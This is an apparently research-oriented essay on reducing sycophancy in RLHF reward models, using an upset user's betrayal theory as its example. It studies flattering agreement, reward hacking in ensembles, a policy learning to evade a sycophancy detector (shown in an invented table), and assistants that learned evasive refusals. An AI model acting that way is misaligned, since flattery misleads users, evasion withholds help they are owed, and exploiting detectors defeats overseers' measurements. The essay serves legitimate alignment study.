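High scores on such tests are weak evidence of good ordinary personal advice. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI model, the blogger thezvi objected that the company's mental-health scores record only whether an answer broke a policy, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the user. An answer that endorses the betrayal theory probably breaks no policy, and it could pass every check for self-harm and delusion yet still lead the user to lose a friend.

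OpenAI has a method that could measure this. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took anonymized conversations that were broadly representative of recent use, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results automatically. Anthropic's continuation test instead starts from conversations chosen for their failures. With a grader for unwarranted agreement and pushback, a company could use OpenAI's method to compare assistants trained with and without the removed conversations.

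## Experiments on relabeling and on adding a few examples

Anthropic's training on synthetic relationship conversations and OpenAI's work with clinicians both replaced ordinary judgments with more careful ones, but each company changed other things at the same time. Nobody appears to have trained reward models on old and new labels for the same emotional conversations and compared the results. Smaller experiments have tested separate steps, from finding the conversations to choosing who labels them, and a developer has to combine their findings into a plan.

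### Finding the conversations that need labels

A developer who deliberately deleted relationship advice knows that it is missing. But a privacy filter may also have removed conversation types that nobody listed, and users will bring up subjects that the data never covered. Bai and colleagues tried to detect prompts on missing subjects without knowing those subjects in advance. Using only their helpfulness prompts, they built a measure of distance from those prompts and checked whether prompts from the harmlessness task were farther away.

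The method runs each familiar prompt through a language model and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, $v$. From these lists it computes the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new prompt is

$$D(v) = (v - \mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)$$

The distance is large when a prompt differs from the average in a way that familiar prompts rarely do. Suppose each prompt is described by only two numbers, one for emotional wording and one for fiction. With the personal conversations removed, most of the emotional wording left in the data comes from requests for stories, so the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9. A request for a sad story is one standard deviation above average on both, which gives it a distance of about 1. The message about the silent friend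 is one standard deviation above average on emotional wording and one below on fiction, which gives it a distance of 20. A measure that ignored the correlation would give both a distance of 2. Bai and colleagues subtract this simpler measure from the full one, so their final score mostly reflects unusual combinations.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar prompt gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best layer of their 52-billion-parameter model reached about 0.85 without any examples of harmlessness prompts, and 0.94 with ten. With ten examples, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

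The practical effect depends on how common the missing type is. Suppose 60 prompts in every 1,000 ask for personal guidance, as in Anthropic's sample, and the developer accepts flagging 5% of all other prompts by mistake. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 flags about 26 of the 60, along with 47 other prompts. With an AUROC of 0.94, it flags about 43 of the 60 and the same number of others. Collecting 400 guidance conversations for labeling would then mean reading about 840 flagged prompts instead of about 6,700 random ones. The real figures could be quite different for emotional conversations, because Bai and colleagues were separating ordinary requests from attempts to provoke the model.

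The distance measure was proposed as a way to reject unfamiliar prompts. For the user with the silent friend, a rejection would be another stock referral, so the measure is better used to choose what to label. A large distance shows only that the reward model's training data had no similar comparison, and the scores may still be right.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a way to penalize unfamiliar answers during best-of-N selection. A second network learns to predict the reward model's early-layer features on typical answers from the policy. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, and the system lowers that answer's score before picking a winner. Training the second network takes prompts but no labels, which creates a problem after filtering. If the developer includes emotional prompts, the second network will learn to treat them as familiar, even though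 the reward model was never trained on comparisons of that type. If the developer leaves them out, every answer about the silent friend may look unfamiliar, and an equal penalty on all the answers doesn't change which one wins.

#### What an ensemble adds

Another approach is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. In the earlier worked example, the models from the three removal cases fit the retained data equally well but give reward gaps of +0.8, 0 and −0.8. A developer who happened to train all three would see their scores differ on the panic-attack conversation and know that the data did not determine the gap.

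In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models. On helpfulness data from Bai and colleagues' project, the largest of these models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of half a point. Ordinary accuracy tests like this one did not reveal how much the models disagreed. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

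Averaging the scores of five reward models helped. On a summarization task, answers chosen by an ensemble from five pretraining runs beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. All three win rates may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

The ensembles failed where all the members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the labels gave no reason to favor lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, or with any of three of the five individual reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when the choice between answers is close but underestimate it far from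 the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A removed conversation type is such a region. In the worked example, the starting language model determined the reward gap, so five reward models built on one language model would probably share its bias and agree. Building them on Llama, Gemma and Qwen should produce more disagreement, because Christian and colleagues found large differences between those families, though all three were trained on much of the same internet text.

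Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem into formulas. For $J$ models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$,

$$\text{variance of the ensemble's error} = \sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho \right)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2 \, \frac{J-1}{J} \, (1 - \rho)$$

With five models and independent errors, the ensemble's error variance is $0.2\sigma^2$ and the disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, the error variance rises to $0.84\sigma^2$ and the disagreement falls to $0.16\sigma^2$, so the ensemble is less reliable even though its members agree more.

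They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If every reward model in the ensemble overrates validating answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where validating answers really are that good. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, which for the silent friend means careful human judgment. One group of judges is not quite enough, because any mistake they make looks just like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures that work in different ways.

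Later work has also found weaknesses in ensembles. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned grade-school mathematics from the judgments of several evaluator models. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but in long runs the reward still kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with one. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared methods of estimating the uncertainty of a reward model's score and found that the best method depended on the setting. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which picking the comparisons that an ensemble disagreed about for labeling worked no better than picking at random. Disagreement can be a reason to label a conversation, but developers should also label a random sample and not skip conversations just because the ensemble agrees on them.

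### How many labels it takes

The most encouraging result comes from Clymer and colleagues, who took the training sets for several of their distribution shifts, each with about 650 examples, and replaced 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of them with examples of the type they would test on. For most of the shifts they tried, replacing 1% was enough to change the result completely. One of these was the sycophancy set about copying a user's mistake, where six examples greatly raised the accuracy of a reward model that had scored below chance after training on ordinary instructions and exam questions.

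Adding a few examples of the test type made little difference for another shift, where the better answer was always the shorter one in the training data and the longer one in the test data. The reward model still chose short answers when 65 of its 650 training examples came from the test type.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model memorized the exceptions. Its training loss fell almost to zero, so it had fitted all 65 of them, but it could have done so by remembering each one while keeping the rule that worked for all 585 retained pairs. In the sycophancy case, the model probably learned no equally firm rule about users' mistakes from the ordinary instructions, so the six new examples had little to override. The preferred answers in that set also tend to share the same words, and six examples are enough for the model to learn them.

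The two-feature example shows the same contrast. If the retained data don't determine $a - b$, a few new comparisons can, because nothing in the retained data conflicts with them. If the retained data reward agreement for its own sake, the new comparisons do conflict with them, and the reward model can fit both only if it can tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

Emotional conversations probably fall in between. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favored the more agreeable answer when the user was right. This supports a rule of agreeing, but much less uniformly than the data support the rule about length. The new examples therefore have to teach the reward model to favor answers that accept what the user has grounds for and question what they don't. This is another reason to include upset users who are right, since a reward model could otherwise fit the labels by penalizing agreement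 whenever a message sounds upset.

The experiment used one language model from 2023 and a test set with repetitive wording, so six examples is not a sensible number to plan on. A developer can label in batches, retrain after each one, and track the reward gap on test conversations that different people wrote in different words. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five points takes about 250 test pairs.

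The most obvious objection to relabeling is its cost, which can be roughly estimated. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, relabeling 1% means relabeling 400 pairs. If three experts each spend five minutes per pair on those and on 250 test pairs, the work takes about 160 hours. If 10% must be relabeled, the 4,000 training pairs alone take 1,000 hours. A company that trains assistants can afford even that, though many academic groups can't.

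Labels are more useful for some conversations than for others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants on messages that each contained one doubtful claim. On average, the assistants agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the overall rate by 7 points. Many products now add such profiles from memory. A relabeled set of only messages without profiles, from users who seem open to disagreement, would miss the conversations where assistants do worst.

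### Who judges the answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known case of replacing the labels for one conversation type. It responded to a problem in the crowdworker project described earlier, where people had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests and the assistant learned to say that it couldn't answer. Many of the same Anthropic researchers kept this conversation type but had a language model judge all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Humans still judged the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons.

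For each harmful prompt, the assistant wrote two answers. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles chosen at random. One principle asked which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two answers became the labels, and a reward model was trained on these and human labels together. Crowdworkers comparing the assistants judged the resulting one less harmful than one trained on human labels and at least as helpful for a given level of harmlessness. It almost never gave evasive answers.

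The experiment doesn't show that AI judges are better than people. The new assistant had also learned from its own revised answers before the preference stage, and the crowdworkers who compared the assistants were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion. The people who supplied the older human labels weren't told to do this. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a better description of a good answer, which human raters could also have followed. That is good news for a developer thinking of deleting a conversation type because of its labels, since it suggests that the instructions were a large part of the problem.

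Labels given as probabilities also worked much better than labels that simply picked one answer. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became nearly certain every time, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% is matched by a reward gap of 0.41, while a label of 100% keeps widening the gap for as long as training continues.

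#### What the judge is told to value

A grading instruction can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. The values came from a catalog of 3,602 that AI models had expressed in real conversations. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading instruction that stressed it and another that stressed its opposite. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 40 times, once with each instruction, using an AI judge's grades as the reward.

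After 1,000 steps, the models trained under instructions that stressed the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for those trained under the opposite instructions. With a neutral instruction, the rate was 37.89%. The gap between the first two groups had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values.

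None of the instructions mentioned sycophancy, but several called for it in other words. For supportiveness, the judge was to reward answers that "validate their views", and for social harmony, it was to favor answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Supportiveness had the largest effect, almost 6 points. The researchers chose these values to find an effect, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary instructions. With 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

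The effect was also small. Models trained with judges instructed to challenge users still agreed inappropriately in more than a third of tests, a rate only one percentage point below that with the neutral instruction. Better wording alone did not fix the problem in this small model within 1,000 training steps. However, the training prompts covered every topic, and the judge graded single answers on a five-point scale. Directly comparing answers in the relevant conversations might have a larger effect.

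#### An instruction for the friend conversation

An instruction that asks for "empathy" leaves the judge to decide whether empathy includes taking the user's side. For the conversation about the silent friend, a developer could write this instead:

> The user is hurt because a friend has not replied for two weeks, and takes the silence as proof of betrayal. Labelers should judge separately how each answer handles the feeling and the claim. An answer passes on the feeling if it acknowledges the hurt without belittling it, and extra warmth earns no extra credit. It fails on the claim if it treats the silence as proof of betrayal or promises that nothing is wrong. If the user gives other evidence, such as a lie the friend has admitted, the answer should accept what that evidence supports. Labelers should choose the answer that passes both tests, record a tie if both answers do, and reject the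 pair and ask for a new answer if neither does.

Four short answers show how it works.

| Answer | Feeling | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| "That really hurts. Real friends don't go quiet. Cut this one off." | Pass | Fail |
| "That really hurts. People go quiet for many reasons. Could you ask what happened?" | Pass | Pass |
| "Silence proves nothing. You are jumping to conclusions." | Fail | Pass |
| "That really hurts, but I'm sure your friend still cares about you." | Pass | Fail |

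The second answer is better than each of the others for a different reason. The first and second answers are equally warm, so the reward model can learn only about the endorsement from that pair. The second and third both question the inference, but the third is cold. The instruction rejects pairs like the first and third because the rater would have to choose between kindness and judgment, and the reward model would learn something unwanted whichever answer won.

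#### When the judges disagree

Experts won't always agree, even with good instructions. The three practitioners who checked the PRMB counseling pairs all chose the same reply 84% of the time, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed less often than that. Disagreement may be worse on questions of belief. Clymer and colleagues had a student check samples from seven of their datasets. The student agreed with at least 95% of the labels in each of six datasets, but with only 14 of 23 in the seventh, which came from a forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. Those labels recorded which comment had received more votes, so the student's choices may have been better than the labels.

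When experts disagree, a developer can use the share who prefer an answer as its label. If five of seven prefer the questioning answer, the label is 71% and the target reward gap is −0.92. An even split gives a target gap of zero. With these labels, the policy roughly keeps its starting behavior on questions that divide the experts, which is a defensible result.

A related objection is that every instruction to an AI judge contains values, which can be easy to overlook. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' randomly chosen values was environmental consciousness, and the judge's instruction was to affirm a user's environmental framing even when the scientific evidence was mixed. An AI judge applies such a preference to every conversation it labels, whereas human experts at least differ from one another. If the AI judge also comes from the same family as the reward model, their errors are likely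 to overlap, and comparing them will reveal little.

Deletion is still not neutral, because a reward model without labels falls back on the values of the language model it started from. Relabeling at least puts the values in a document that outsiders can read and dispute. It helps if the judges did not write the messages, come from different backgrounds, and can record that an answer depends on the user's faith or values and has no single correct rating.

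### Cheaper changes to the data

Some methods need few or no new judgments. The oldest uses synthetic data. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) took labeled examples from 17 public language datasets and turned each into a statement that was plainly true or false. A made-up user then gave an opinion about the statement, unrelated to whether the statement was true. The researchers removed statements whose truth a model didn't already know, since it could only have guessed the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on the correct responses to the rest.

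The lack of connection makes the data useful. Agreement and accuracy always went together in the worked example's retained data, but when the user is wrong half the time, agreeing is inaccurate half the time. Preference pairs built on the same principle would give a reward model the information it lacks, at almost no cost. But the method needs statements with known answers. It might help with the question about the panic attack, which has a medical answer, but it can't produce a correct answer about why a friend has gone quiet. The design also doesn't test whether a habit learned from bare statements carries over to conversations with a frightened user.

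A second method edits existing answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, had a model rewrite the rejected answer to include that bias, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Reward models fine-tuned on these pairs, along with some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, became less biased on all five features in the study. They improved most on jargon and vagueness, and less on flattery.

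In this design, the rejected answer was already the worse one, so a reward model can often rank the new pair correctly without detecting the flattery. A stricter version would start from the better answer and add only a sentence that endorses the betrayal theory. The two answers would then match in warmth, length and advice, so the model could learn only from the endorsement. An editor could also make the opposite pair for a user with good evidence, in which the preferred answer accepts that evidence.

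*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) changes the training method rather than the preference pairs. To test the method, the researchers added sycophantic opening phrases to 40% of a preference dataset, mostly to the preferred answers. On examples without the added phrases, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model generally had the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. Their method reduced the influence of the phrases. The result is modest, because a stock phrase is much easier to isolate than an answer that implicitly accepts one side of a story.

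#### Reweighting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose reweighting but did not train a model to test it. Its effect would depend a good deal on which pairs lose weight. Suppose raters chose the agreeing answer in 60% of the panic-attack comparisons. If the developer halves the weight of all these comparisons, the ratio is still 60 to 40, and a reward model that fits them still reaches a gap of +0.41. The only change is that these comparisons have less influence on scores elsewhere.

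To change the gap, the developer has to reduce the weight of the comparisons in which the rater endorsed the false belief. If those count for a fraction $w$ of their usual weight, the gap becomes

$$\ln \frac{0.6\,w}{0.4}$$

This is 0 when $w$ is two-thirds. When $w$ is one-sixth, it is −1.39, the same as in the relabeling case. But anyone who can identify those comparisons knows which labels are wrong and could correct them. Reweighting makes the most sense when the developer has an automatic grader that is right on average but not reliable enough to overrule a person on any one pair.

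### Penalizing agreement directly

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract something from its score. Shapira and colleagues asked for the smallest such change that would stop training from making a policy more sycophantic. With $A$ equal to 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - c \, A(x, y)$$

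on prompts that convey a false belief, with no change on any others. The smallest sufficient penalty is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; \lambda \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $\lambda$, $m_1$ and $m_0$ have the same meaning as in the earlier amplification formula. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, $c$ is simply the reward gap, when that gap is positive. For the panic-attack conversation with its original labels, a penalty of 0.41 keeps the policy at its starting rate of 30% agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting this condition is closer to the one that ordinary training would have produced. To reach the 10% of the relabeling case, the penalty would have to be about 1.8.

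Calculating $c$ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps average sycophancy from rising, though the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. It needs no preference labels, so a developer could apply it to a conversation type that a filter has removed. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward of the same general kind when training GPT-5.

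This approach depends on the detector that supplies $A$. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its output from the reward. Optimizing for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version in training. They warn that a stance is often implicit, that neutrality is hard to tell from mild endorsement, and that a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

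An invented example shows how that happens. Suppose the detector flags 90% of agreeing answers but also 20% of correcting ones, because it misclassifies their warmth as agreement. The policy starts at 30% agreement, the reward gap is +0.41, $\lambda$ is 1, and the developer sets the penalty at 2.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the false belief | 30% | 15% |
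| Share of those that the detector misses | 10% | 45% |
| Share of correcting answers that are warm enough to be flagged | 20% | 3% |

Sycophancy halves, but the detector now misses nearly half of what remains, and the warm corrections have almost disappeared. With a penalty of 10, the detector would find almost no agreement, although about 7% of the answers would still agree. The developer therefore needs a second measure of sycophancy that isn't used in training.

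The friend conversation is a further problem because the formula applies only to false beliefs, and the betrayal theory is merely unsupported. A developer who penalized all agreement instead would also penalize agreement with users who are right. In the two-feature example, an answer that agrees with a correct user scores 2 and its competitor scores 0, so a penalty of 2 for agreement on every prompt would erase the difference.

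Fein and colleagues had more success correcting a simpler bias that also affects this conversation, the preference for confident wording. They fitted a correction and tried it on an unfamiliar benchmark, where it changed the reward models' choice in 257 cases. An AI judge rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 2.4 for the old choices to 3.3 for the new ones. The correction therefore carried over to new data, but the test measured only how uncertain the answers sounded, so it doesn't show that the new choices were better.

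### Correcting too much

The last objection is that an assistant trained to question people may become cold or contradict them for no reason. Early work already had this problem. When Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional models for too long, some became too harsh toward users who had asked something harmful. Others responded to most such prompts by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", including one who had asked whether white people were superior. The reward model had apparently learned to give high scores to answers that looked caring, so the policy added this language whether or not it fit.

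Judges instructed against flattery can favor cold answers. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the instruction opposite to courtesy called for "blunt honesty", with corrections delivered without softening even if they made the user uncomfortable. Another instruction rewarded answers that question the user's account. A judge following it would mark down an assistant for believing a user whose friend really had betrayed them.

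Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers. The answers seemed to improve, but the researchers did not measure by how much. Relabeled conversations can also help if they include both users who only want to be heard and users who are right.

The test set should also include users who only want to be heard. If a user has lost a parent and makes no claim that an answer could agree with, the test should compare an answer that focuses on the grief with one that lectures or gives a phone number.
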